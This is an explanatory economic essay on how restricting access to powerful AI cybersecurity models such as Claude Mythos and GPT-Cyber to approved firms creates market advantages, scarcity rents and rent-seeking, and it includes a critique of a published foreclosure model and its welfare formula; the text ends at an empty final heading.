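# Offsetting the market advantage that safety-based AI access restrictions give to approved users

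## What are safety-based access restrictions, and who decides who gets in?

A safety-based access restriction is a decision by an AI developer or a government to let only approved users run a model because others could misuse it to cause serious harm. The practice spread in 2026, after American developers built models that could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. Most approved users are companies, so a restriction meant to keep a model from criminals also denies a useful tool to those companies' unapproved competitors.

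CrowdStrike and Sophos both sell software that protects other companies' computers from intruders. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, named CrowdStrike as a launch partner in a scheme that gave selected organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Sophos was not a launch partner. When Sophos announced that it too had joined, it was using Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. So for about two months, and perhaps longer, CrowdStrike could search its own code with the best flaw-finding tool then in existence, and Sophos could not buy the same thing. The list of launch partners was short, and nothing suggests that Anthropic left Sophos off because it thought the company was a danger.

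*Gated release* means making a model available only to approved users because the developer or a government judges general availability too dangerous. *General release* means making it available to any paying customer on ordinary terms of use. An *admitted firm*, such as CrowdStrike in April, has access to a gated model, while an *excluded firm*, such as Sophos at that time, does not. The *head start* is the time between an admitted firm's first use of a model and the day its rivals can use that model or an equal one. A competing developer can therefore end a head start by making an equal model available to those rivals, even if the first developer would have let it continue.

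The *windfall* is the profit that an admitted firm makes only because its rivals are excluded. If CrowdStrike uses Mythos to fix a security flaw in its own product, the benefit is not windfall, because CrowdStrike would have had it under general release too. If CrowdStrike wins a customer because Sophos could not offer the same check, the profit on that customer is windfall.

A *scarcity rent* is the extra value that a permit or place has because the number available is limited. A taxi licence is worth more in a city that caps the number of taxis, even if the taxis are no better. Similarly, a place in Anthropic's scheme was worth more with fifty members than it would be with fifty thousand.

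### What sets gated release apart

Developers have long charged more for better models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charges $5 per million input tokens for its GPT-5.6 Sol model and $1 for the weaker Luna (tokens are the fragments of words by which developers measure use). Any firm with the money can buy Sol. A safety-based restriction instead admits users based on who they are and what they will use the model for, and they can't get around it by paying more. In June, for example, Anthropic offered the restricted Mythos 5 at the same rate as Fable 5, its publicly available counterpart.

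Early testing looks more like gating, because testers get a product first and report its faults before its general release. But a test ends in that release, whereas Anthropic said at the outset that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's label blurs this distinction a little, since its *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the arrangement a "gated research preview". OpenAI did something between the two in 2019 with its language model GPT-2. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, recounts that OpenAI published larger versions in stages and shared the model with partners while it studied the risks.

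Export controls restrict access by nationality or location, so in principle they give no American firm an advantage over its American rivals. In June 2026, however, one export control came to work much more like a restriction that admits only approved users.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic built Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model, and its skill at breaking software was a by-product of its skill at writing it. In the weeks before the launch, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic reasoned that attackers would soon have similar tools and that defenders should have some time with this one first.

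Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were four large technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services), the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name in the announcement, also got access, bringing the total to roughly 50. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks when the public first heard of it, so their head start began before the launch date.

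The terms limited partners to defensive security work. They could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own important systems and in open-source code. Anthropic expected them to scan source code, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure individual devices, and stage controlled attacks on their own systems (penetration testing). It offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so partners paid little or nothing at first. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days.

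In April, Anthropic chose the members. It described them as organisations that build or maintain critical software infrastructure, which described the existing members more than it set a criterion for new ones. Maintainers of open-source projects could apply through a separate programme, but a commercial security firm that had been left out had no published standard to measure itself against.

Anthropic came closer to a standard for admission on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). They included operators in power, water, healthcare and communications, and many vendors whose code other organisations depend on. The common factor, according to Anthropic, was that a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation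 also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

If a security tool has to be rationed, it makes sense to protect first the systems whose failure would hurt the most people. But reach of that kind closely tracks a company's size. A young security company with 200 clients can't meet the standard, however careful it is, while its large competitor easily can. Anthropic did not present the list as final. It wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need such capabilities, and that it expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. If that forecast was right, a Glasswing member could stay ahead for about a year at most.

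A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to Glasswing members and Fable 5 to everybody. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with the safeguards lifted in selected areas. People outside Glasswing could now use the model, but only as a *safeguarded version*, meaning a generally released version that refuses or blocks the dangerous uses.

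Until that date, excluded firms could not use the model at all, even to write ordinary software. They have since lacked only what the safeguards block, which is now very little for a company that writes accounting software. On one test of scientific work, the gated version scores 75.3% and the safeguarded version 74.6%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the current model. But the safeguards affect most of a security company's work. Anthropic acknowledged in its October announcement, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", because a request to find a flaw looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or a thief.

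### OpenAI's wider gate

OpenAI faced the same problem and gave more people access. Its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in early 2026 and checks who users are. Those who prove more about themselves get fewer refusals. On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing launch, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding levels of verification, the highest of which unlocked a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber, while Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations.

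By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a working attack on a known flaw in a web framework. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses or offers a harmless scanner. The same model writes the attack for users with trusted access, who may need it to check that a repair holds, but refuses to run it against a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI limited to a small set of defenders, runs it. At that stage OpenAI did not intend the Cyber model to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the levels differed more in what the model was permitted to do than in what it was able to do.

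That soon changed when the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber arrived on 22 June. It scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 25.95% for the ordinary model, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). OpenAI had announced Daybreak, its overall cyber-defence effort, on 11 May with partners including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Zscaler, as IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reported. Fortinet and Zscaler had not been among the launch partners of Glasswing. In June OpenAI added a partner programme of nearly thirty security and services firms, including CrowdStrike and Sophos. A firm refused access by one developer may therefore get it from the other, though whether that ends its disadvantage depends on how good the second model is.

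The partner programme also affects what a security company can sell. Under OpenAI's ordinary terms for trusted access, an approved customer may not extend the access to its own customers or build it into a product. But members of the partner programme may use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in what they sell. Two rival firms can therefore both have approved access while only one can use the model for paying clients.

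In August OpenAI sorted its users into two groups, Daybreak Blue for defensive tasks and Daybreak Red for more advanced defence and for offensive testing. Only Red users could use a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* gives OpenAI's own figures for a set of sensitive requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of them, compared with 1.5% for the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol with Blue access. For offensive testing, nearly all of the advantage therefore came with Red access. OpenAI chose those requests for their sensitivity, so the figures exaggerate the difference in everyday work.

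### How the US government entered

Until June, the developers chose their own users. On 2 June, the day Anthropic announced its 150 new members, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release. RUSI points out that the threshold determining which models the order covers is classified.

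Ten days later the Commerce Department, acting on its own, imposed a compulsory restriction. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic saw no straightforward way to comply, so it switched both models off for all customers. The order stemmed from a dispute about a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud backer. He found no risk in it that other public models didn't already pose, Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press reported.

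O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, also describes what happened on 26 June, when the government relented in part. It let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, all of them American organisations. Fable 5 stayed off. This was a strange result from a safety point of view. The version with safeguards, made for everybody, was unavailable, and the more dangerous version was back in use by a chosen few. It was also the sharpest form the competitive problem has taken, since an excluded firm now had neither. (The general models came back later, and by October Anthropic was listing Fable 5.1 among them.)

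On the same day, OpenAI announced that it would begin with a short preview of GPT-5.6 Sol for about 20 customers whom the government had approved. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the process was informal, with OpenAI sharing names with officials and officials giving feedback. OpenAI did not name the customers and said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Unlike Anthropic's restriction, this one did not rest on a judgement that the model was too dangerous to sell. OpenAI's own assessment put Sol below its highest risk threshold for cyberattacks.

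Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has co-written a bipartisan AI bill, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" with no law or process behind their decisions. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, called the result an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. Roytburg and Nolan report that critics also worry that a company has no legal recourse against an unfavorable decision, because there are no published criteria and no appeal.

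The government's role apparently grew in July. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a report by the broadcaster CNBC that the administration was now using a programme called Gold Eagle to dictate which companies could use the restricted models. Both the Glasswing and the Daybreak partner lists needed official approval. CNBC relied on two unnamed people, and the White House insisted that participation was voluntary. The two accounts may be compatible, since each developer had just seen the Commerce Department take a company's best models off the market and, as RUSI points out, a government can also command what a company offers voluntarily. The criteria for choosing recipients did not become public with the report.

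The framework for reviewing models before release is a second secret, which people often confuse with the first. The June order required the framework, and the administration finished it on 1 August and showed it to selected technology companies. It had not published the framework by 9 September, when *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a letter from more than 25 organisations asking for its release. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group, which included organisations from the left and the right. They complained that the biggest developers knew the rules while smaller and open-source developers did not. This gives some companies that make models an advantage over others, which is separate from the advantage among companies that use them. Publishing the framework would not by itself reveal why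 one security firm got access and another did not.

Government access to AI models does not have to be secret. RUSI draws a comparison with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to a model and evaluate it, but under powers published in Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act.

### Who may apply now

By December 2026 access is much broader than in April, and one of the access programmes has published rules. On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and an older scheme for vetted security teams into the Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. All three include its restricted Mythos models, with safeguards that loosen from one tier to the next. The current restricted model, Mythos 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, less than a third of the April price. Its safeguarded version, Fable 5.2, is generally available. Life scientists apply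 through a separate verification programme, because Anthropic treats advanced biology as dangerous in the same way as hacking.

The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
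| Red Team | Penetration testing, writing attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

To get Red Team access, a penetration-testing firm must show one proof of standing in its own name, such as a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw or a recognised testing accreditation. A smaller firm without any such proof can still qualify with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A small competitor can realistically meet these requirements, which are much less demanding than June's 100-million-people standard, but meeting them does not guarantee approval.

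Approval at any tier covers a firm's work on its own systems and any hunting for flaws that it does independently, for instance to collect the rewards that software makers pay for reports. To use the model for clients, a firm needs a separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers prompt the model themselves. In August Anthropic also put Mythos 5 into its own security product, and *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that partners' tools would follow. A firm without approval can therefore benefit from the model as a customer of another company, though this may be of little help if that company is a competitor.

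OpenAI takes applications for Daybreak and is offering defenders $1 billion in credits, according to the programme's page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*. Access is narrower for its newest restricted model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced on 5 November. An organisation needs both Daybreak Red membership and a further approval to use it, as TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) reports. A select group of approved customers gets the model first, with the rest of Daybreak Red to follow. This repeats the pattern of April on a smaller scale, except that the organisations waiting now include some already admitted to the programme. The model costs $20 and $100 per million tokens, far more than OpenAI's general GPT-6 models.

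The government is now most visibly involved in the top tier of Anthropic's scheme, the Specialized tier. Anthropic vets every member of that tier together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). A new applicant must prove it has authority to test critical systems and list the work it cannot do with Red Team access. Existing Glasswing members, including CrowdStrike and Sophos, move into the tier as a group, while a security firm applying for the first time will probably start in a lower tier. If Anthropic rejects its application, the firm can reapply after seven days, but the published rules mention no appeal.

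## How does approved access turn into a market advantage?

Access to a better model makes a firm better at some task. That becomes a market advantage only if the firm wins customers, charges more, or saves money in a way its rivals can't copy. Members of a scheme like Glasswing can gain such an advantage in five main ways, which differ in how long the advantage lasts and how much of it depends on keeping other firms out.

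### Products and services

Anthropic wanted firms to fix their products before attackers found the flaws. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), the economist Thomas Mosk estimated the effect of Mythos by counting the flaws that firms disclosed before and after the April launch. He compared the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, access raised disclosures by about 120%, or roughly 36 flaws per firm each month on top of the usual 29. But CrowdStrike doesn't compete with Chinese router makers, whose flaws make up much of that comparison. Compared with 26 large firms outside China, which are closer to being rivals, the increase was about 40%. That estimate covers only the first two months of the scheme and is on the edge of statistical significance.

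More disclosures don't directly increase sales, because customers can't see the break-ins that were prevented, and a vendor that announces 36 extra flaws a month may even look careless. The advantage probably comes later, when a rival is attacked through a flaw it lacked the tools to find. Rivals also get some of the benefit, because Glasswing members search open-source code as well as their own. An excluded firm that builds on Linux, for example, gets their repairs to Linux for free.

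A security company can also sell services that use the model. If it could scan clients' code with Mythos, an excluded competitor would have nothing as good to offer. Glasswing's rules did not allow this in April. That month, CrowdStrike launched QuiltWorks, a service that helps companies find and fix flaws. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, said the rules kept Mythos out of the service. He still described "a deluge" of demand, according to CRN's *How CrowdStrike Is Helping The Industry To Withstand AI-Driven Vulnerability Deluge*.

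Most of that demand probably wasn't windfall, because news of Mythos frightened companies into spending on security, and Sophos could sell to them too. Only the customers who chose CrowdStrike because of its access should count as windfall. Bernard also suggested that some other members "maybe don't abide by the rules", though he named nobody, and the members included competitors of his. The route has since opened through OpenAI's partner programme and Anthropic's approvals for client work.

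Mythos Preview's abilities also went beyond security. Anthropic reported that it had the highest scores yet on a variety of coding tasks. The terms allowed only defensive work, but defending software is hard to separate from writing it. According to Anthropic, many partners use the model to check products before release. Anthropic also counts rewriting old code in memory-safe languages, which rule out a common type of flaw, as defensive work. A vendor that rewrites an ageing product this way makes it safer and probably easier to extend. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any member also used Mythos for ordinary product work.

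This advantage was largest in the nine weeks from the launch to 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to everybody. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 beat OpenAI's and Google's models on every benchmark, so excluded firms got a very good general model at once. Its safeguards pass risky requests to a weaker model, but Anthropic's early figures showed no handover in more than 95% of sessions (Quartz, 2026). The gap reopened for a while in late June, when Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5.

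### Skill and reputation

A firm that gets a model early also learns early how to work with it. Much of this learning goes into the harness, the set of prompts, tools and helper programs that surrounds a model. CrowdStrike's chief technology officer, Elia Zaitsev, said that between 20% and 80% of the flaws Mythos reported in the company's tests were false alarms, depending on the harness (*CrowdStrike Providing Massive ‘Benefit’ To Partners With Access To Frontier AI Models*, CRN, 2026). An engineer who checks five reports would find, on average, one real flaw at the 80% rate and four at the 20% rate. A firm that has learned how to cut false alarms from 80% to 20% will keep that skill after its rivals get the model, so this advantage can outlast the head start.

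An excluded firm could probably learn much of that skill on public models, but not all of it. Zaitsev also said that with the right harness, Anthropic's public model Opus 4.6 could do "virtually everything that Mythos can do". If so, Sophos could have learned most of the same lessons on Opus. But CrowdStrike sells a platform that works with any model, which gives it a reason to play down the differences between models. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap when it had both models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, as Mosk reports.

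The last advantage is reputation. On launch day, CrowdStrike told customers in *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that it was a "founding member" of Glasswing. Zaitsev later told the consultancies that resell CrowdStrike's products that he was one of very few people in the world who had tried any of these models. One of those resellers told CRN that CrowdStrike had put itself in "pole position". Membership was helping to sell QuiltWorks even though that service still couldn't use Mythos. This advantage was weaker for less prominent members, because Anthropic hadn't published their names. It later told partners that they could generally disclose their involvement, according to teiss' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*.

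### Separating the windfall from the value of the model

An admitted firm's profits before and after it joins don't reveal its windfall. The right comparison is with a world in which its rivals have the model too:

windfall = profit with gated access − profit under general release

Suppose the model cuts the cost of checking a client's code by $1,000. If every security firm has the model, competition will lower the price of a check by about $1,000, and the clients will get the saving. If only one firm has it, that firm can leave its price unchanged and keep the $1,000. Its whole gain is then windfall, even though the model is doing useful work. By contrast, when JPMorganChase uses Mythos to prevent a theft, it keeps most of the benefit whether or not other banks have the model, so very little of the benefit is windfall.

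The reputation a firm gains from approved access is almost entirely a windfall from the restriction, since being a founding member would carry no prestige if every firm were one. Most of the value a firm gets from repairing its own products would also have come with general release. Services and early learning fall in between, and how much of their value is windfall depends on how hard the firms in a market compete.

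Approved access probably gives many companies only a small advantage, because a newer model doesn't change much for them. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economists Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the way most firms are organised holds them back more than a lack of intelligence does. They give the example of a tax authority using AI to flag fraud. Existing models can already do much of the analysis, but every adverse decision still needs a legal justification and can be appealed. If a six-month-old model is nearly as useful as the latest one, a six-month head start gives little advantage. The argument is weaker for software security, where finding the flaw has long been the slow and expensive part, and Garicano and Saa-Requejo treat coding as an exception.

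### Import licences and the cost of competing for them

Economists have studied a similar problem with import licences. When a government lets in fewer goods than people want to buy, the price at home rises above the price abroad. A licence holder can buy abroad, sell at home and keep the difference, which is called a scarcity rent.

Anne Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) estimated the value of import licences in Turkey in 1968. A sample of imports cost 1,443 million lira after duties and landing charges, and sold wholesale for 3,568 million. If wholesalers needed a 50% markup to cover their normal costs, the remaining 1,404 million lira was the value of the licences. Scaled up to all imports, that was about 15% of Turkey's national product. For India in 1964, Krueger put rents of all kinds at 7.3% of national income, with import licences accounting for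 about 70% of those rents.

Firms compete for prizes this large, and Krueger described how they do so under different ways of allocating import licences. If officials allocate licences by factory capacity, firms build factories they don't need. If officials divide licences among all applicants, too many small importers enter the business. If officials choose recipients at their own discretion, firms spend money on trips to the capital, jobs for officials' relatives, and bribes.

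Krueger's main result is that this effort can cost society as much as the licences are worth. Suppose that farm workers earn a wage *w*. Distributing the imports takes *H* people, who earn more than *w* because licences are scarce. Others leave farming to try for a licence, and they keep coming until the average income of the *H* holders and the *S* unsuccessful seekers has fallen to *w*. The whole group then earns *w* × (*H* + *S*). The holders' work is worth *w* × *H* at the ordinary wage, so the rent must be the remainder, *w* × *S*. But *w* × *S* is also what the seekers could have earned by farming. The country has lost food worth as much as the rent and gained no extra imports. (If each extra farm worker adds less than the one before, the loss is somewhat smaller.)

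Governments can either close the contest and openly favour a few firms, or open it and look fairer while more effort goes to waste. Anthropic's choices in 2026 involved the same trade-off. In April it invited members, so firms had little to gain by preparing applications, but Sophos could reasonably ask why CrowdStrike was included. In October it opened applications, so security firms now have a reason to spend money on certificates and paperwork.

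The comparison has limits. An import quota fixes the number of licences, whereas Anthropic has apparently set no limit on the number of approved firms, so one firm's approval doesn't take another's place. Each new approval also makes the existing ones worth less. Some of the effort firms put into winning approval is useful in itself. A firm can help its case for Red Team access by discovering a flaw in widely used software, which makes other people safer even if Anthropic turns the firm down. Lobbying the White House for a place on a partner list has no such benefit and is much closer to what Krueger described.

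### Who keeps the rent?

The government collects the gap between the foreign and domestic price under a tariff, but under a quota the licence holders collect this rent unless the government charges them for the licences. An AI developer that restricts access to a model is in the government's position and can take some of the rent by charging for access.

In a hypothetical market of ten equal firms, a developer gives two firms access to a gated model and excludes the other eight for six months. The exclusion is worth $6 million a month to each admitted firm, or $36 million each over the six months. If the model also saves each admitted firm $2 million a month, that saving isn't counted, because the firm would get it under general release too. The developer charges each admitted firm $12 million for access, on top of the ordinary price of using the model, so each keeps a windfall of $24 million.

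| | Each admitted firm | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Value of exclusion over six months | $36 million | $72 million |
| Developer's charge for admission | $12 million | $24 million |
| Windfall the firms keep | $24 million | $48 million |

Krueger's result applies here too. Before the developer chooses, each of the ten firms has a one-in-five chance of $24 million, which is worth $4.8 million on average. A firm might rationally spend up to that amount on lobbying, certificates and consultants. If all ten do, they spend $48 million, as much as the two winners will keep. Real firms would probably spend less, since Krueger's result relies on newcomers joining the contest until it is no longer profitable, and here only ten firms compete. If the developer charged the full $36 million, the firms would gain nothing by competing for access, but the developer would then have a financial reason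 to keep access restricted.

So far Anthropic seems to have taken little of the rent. In April it listed Mythos Preview output at five times the price of Opus 4.6 output, but its usage credits would have covered up to about $2 million of use for each of the roughly 50 organisations. The higher price may also have reflected higher costs, since Zaitsev called the model "painfully slow and incredibly expensive to use". In June Anthropic gave the gated and public models the same price, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the current public version at the same rate as Mythos 5.2. Any scarcity rent therefore goes to the admitted firms, or to their customers if those firms compete hard with one another. OpenAI may be keeping more of the rent by charging more for GPT-6 Cyber, though part of the higher price could reflect the cost of vetting users and running the model.

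Competition usually limits what developers can charge. Garicano and Saa-Requejo point out that a business can switch models by changing a setting, and that cheap open models cap prices. But that cap holds only when customers have a close substitute. In April no other developer offered anything close to Mythos Preview for finding flaws, so Anthropic could probably have charged its members much more.

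### Besanson's model of tiered access

A related worry concerns the developers themselves. Vipra and Korinek (2023) warned in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that companies with the best models could extend their market power into the businesses that use those models. Economists call it foreclosure when a supplier shuts its customers out of a market where it also competes. *The Inference Bottleneck*, an April working paper by Gaston Besanson (2026), applies this idea to gated models and discusses Glasswing.

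In Besanson's basic model, one developer sells access to application makers and also runs an application of its own. It can slow down the service it gives them. That wins customers for its own application, but it loses access fees when application makers leave. An extension covers the case where the developer keeps its best model from most of them. It uses two quantities. The tier gap, τ, is the difference in capability between the gated model and the best generally available one, as a share of the gated model's capability:

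τ = (gated score − public score) / gated score

The exclusivity, κ, is the fraction of paying customers who can't use the gated model. It is 0 if everybody has access and close to 1 if almost nobody does.

In Besanson's Proposition 5, the developer's gain from foreclosure rises with each of τ and κ whenever the other is above zero. A wider gap improves the applications of the developer and its partners while everyone else's stay the same, so customers leave the excluded firms. When the developer excludes one more firm, that firm's application gets worse and some of its customers move to the developer.

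For Mythos in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95. Besanson uses their product, τ·κ, which is about 0.24 to 0.38, as one trigger for a proposed set of conduct rules. The proposition shows that the gain rises with each quantity, but not that it is proportional to their product, so 0.38 can't be read as a share of anyone's revenue. The product also leaves out how long the exclusion lasts, which matters as much as the monthly amount in the ten-firm example.

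Later tests support the estimate of τ quite well. The table shows the results of applying the formula to the scores Mosk reports for Mythos Preview and Anthropic's scores for the current models.

| Test | Gated model | Alternative | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (writing working attacks) | Mythos Preview, 57.2 | GPT-5.5, 40.7 | 0.29 |
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, 57.2 | Claude Opus 4.8, 38.1 | 0.33 |
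| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview, 57.2 | GLM-5.2 (Chinese), 21.4 | 0.63 |
| Attacks on 898 known flaws | Mythos Preview, 157 | GPT-5.5, 120 | 0.24 |
| Scientific research tasks | Mythos 5.2, 75.3% | Fable 5.2, 74.6% | 0.01 |

For American firms that could use the best public models, two of the three cybersecurity results in the table fall inside Besanson's range, and the third, 0.24, is just below it. For Chinese firms, which had to rely on domestic models, the gap was about twice as large. For scientific work, the gap has almost disappeared. OpenAI's figures for sensitive hacking requests, 95% against 1.5%, would give a τ of 0.98. A single τ for a developer doesn't mean much, because the gap depends on what the customer wants to do.

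The figure for κ is harder to defend. Besanson bases it on the "≈12" launch partners, leaving out the more than 40 other organisations with access. Besanson also reports that Anthropic has over 300,000 business customers. If 50 of them have access, κ is 0.9998, whereas a κ of 0.95 would mean that 15,000 had access. The correction hardly changes the product, which becomes 0.25 to 0.40.

But κ should be calculated from the rival firms in one market, not from all of Anthropic's customers. It matters a lot to CrowdStrike whether Sophos has Mythos, but not whether a bakery does. The proof of Proposition 5 uses the number of rival firms in one market, unlike the definition and the estimate. In the ten-firm market, κ would be 0.8 however many customers the developer has elsewhere. If the developer admitted all ten firms, κ would be zero in that market and the windfall would disappear, even with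 299,990 other customers shut out.

The proof of Proposition 5 multiplies a partner's quality by 1 + τ, but the definition of τ implies dividing by 1 − τ. At τ = 0.4 that means an improvement of 67% instead of 40%. This doesn't change the direction of any result. A more serious problem is that the part about κ leaves out lost fees. An excluded firm stops paying for the gated model, and the developer has to weigh that loss against the customers it gains, as it does in Besanson's basic model. By Besanson's figures, Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from selling to businesses, so excluding most of them could easily cost it more than it gains. The claim that the gain always rises with κ is therefore too strong.

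Besanson also writes that these rents last as long as the developer withholds the model, because competition among public models doesn't erode them. That is plausible if there is only one developer, as Besanson assumes, but not once a second developer offers the excluded firms an equally good model.

The main limitation of Proposition 5 is that it measures the developer's profit and not what CrowdStrike gains over Sophos, although the proof gives every partner the better model. The same theory of demand, called logit, can fill part of this gap. In it, a firm's market share is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of its quality minus its price. Suppose ten equal firms each have 10% of the market, the gated model raises quality by 0.3, prices don't change and every customer buys from one of the ten. If two firms have the model, each rises to 12.6% and the other eight fall to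 9.3%. If all ten have it, each has 10% again. The extra 2.6 points come entirely from exclusion, because the model improves the product by the same amount in both cases. The 0.3 is invented, so the result isn't an estimate for real security firms.

### An error in the welfare formula

A developer can profit from gating a model and still be right to gate it, if the gate prevents enough harm. Besanson accepts this and gives a formula for it in an appendix. Let *M* be the benefit that the market gets from the model, *E* the expected harm if anyone can use it, and *G* the fraction of that harm that the gate prevents. In simplified notation, the printed formula for total welfare is:

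*W* = *M* − *E* (only if access is unrestricted) + *E* × (1 − *G*)

The last term is the harm that still happens despite the gate, and the formula adds it as if it were a benefit. It should subtract it:

*W* = *M* − *E* × (1 − *G*)

Under general release, *G* is zero, so the corrected formula subtracts all of *E* and needs no separate term for unrestricted access. The mistake may be a slip, because replacing (1 − *G*) with *G* in the printed version and subtracting *E* in every case also gives the correct answer.

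In a hypothetical case, *M* is $100 billion under general release and $90 billion under gating, because fewer firms can use the model. *E* is $40 billion, and a good gate prevents 90% of it.

| | Printed formula | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|
| General release | $100 billion | $60 billion |
| A gate that prevents 90% of the harm | $94 billion | $86 billion |
| A gate that prevents none of it | $130 billion | $50 billion |

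The printed formula ranks the useless gate first and general release second, while the corrected one ranks the good gate first and the useless gate last. Gating is worthwhile when *E* × *G* is larger than the fall in *M*. In this example, the good gate prevents $36 billion of harm and costs $10 billion. Besanson concludes that gating can be good for society if the danger is large and the gate works. That follows from the corrected formula but not from the printed one.

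Real values for *E* and *G* are hard to find. Besanson doesn't estimate either separately, but puts the net effect of gating in cybersecurity between a $5 billion loss and a $5 billion gain a year, with zero as the central case.

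## What evidence is there that admitted firms have gained?

There is fairly good evidence that firms with access to Mythos found many more flaws in their own software. The evidence that they won customers or raised profits because their rivals were excluded is much weaker. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the financial gain from that exclusion.

### Flaws found

Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic for other companies, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

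These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model, and outsiders can't check the total because partners keep unrepaired flaws secret. The severity ratings may also be too high. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical, and judged 1,587 to be real and only 1,094 to deserve the rating. If Mythos also rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, the number of serious ones could be nearer 6,000, still about 120 per organisation.

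Mosk's count of public disclosures is better evidence because it doesn't depend on Anthropic. Besides the overall increase, Mosk found that disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times relative to Chinese firms. Flaws found by a firm's own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month at the average Glasswing firm, which is the clearest sign that the model made the difference. Vendors also fixed outsider-reported flaws as quickly as before.

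There is no sign yet that the admitted firms suffered fewer attacks. Before and after the launch, they disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, and Mosk found no significant change relative to large firms outside China. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate improvement. Attacks in those months also relied largely on flaws that attackers had found before April, so a benefit could still appear later.

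### Whose software got repaired?

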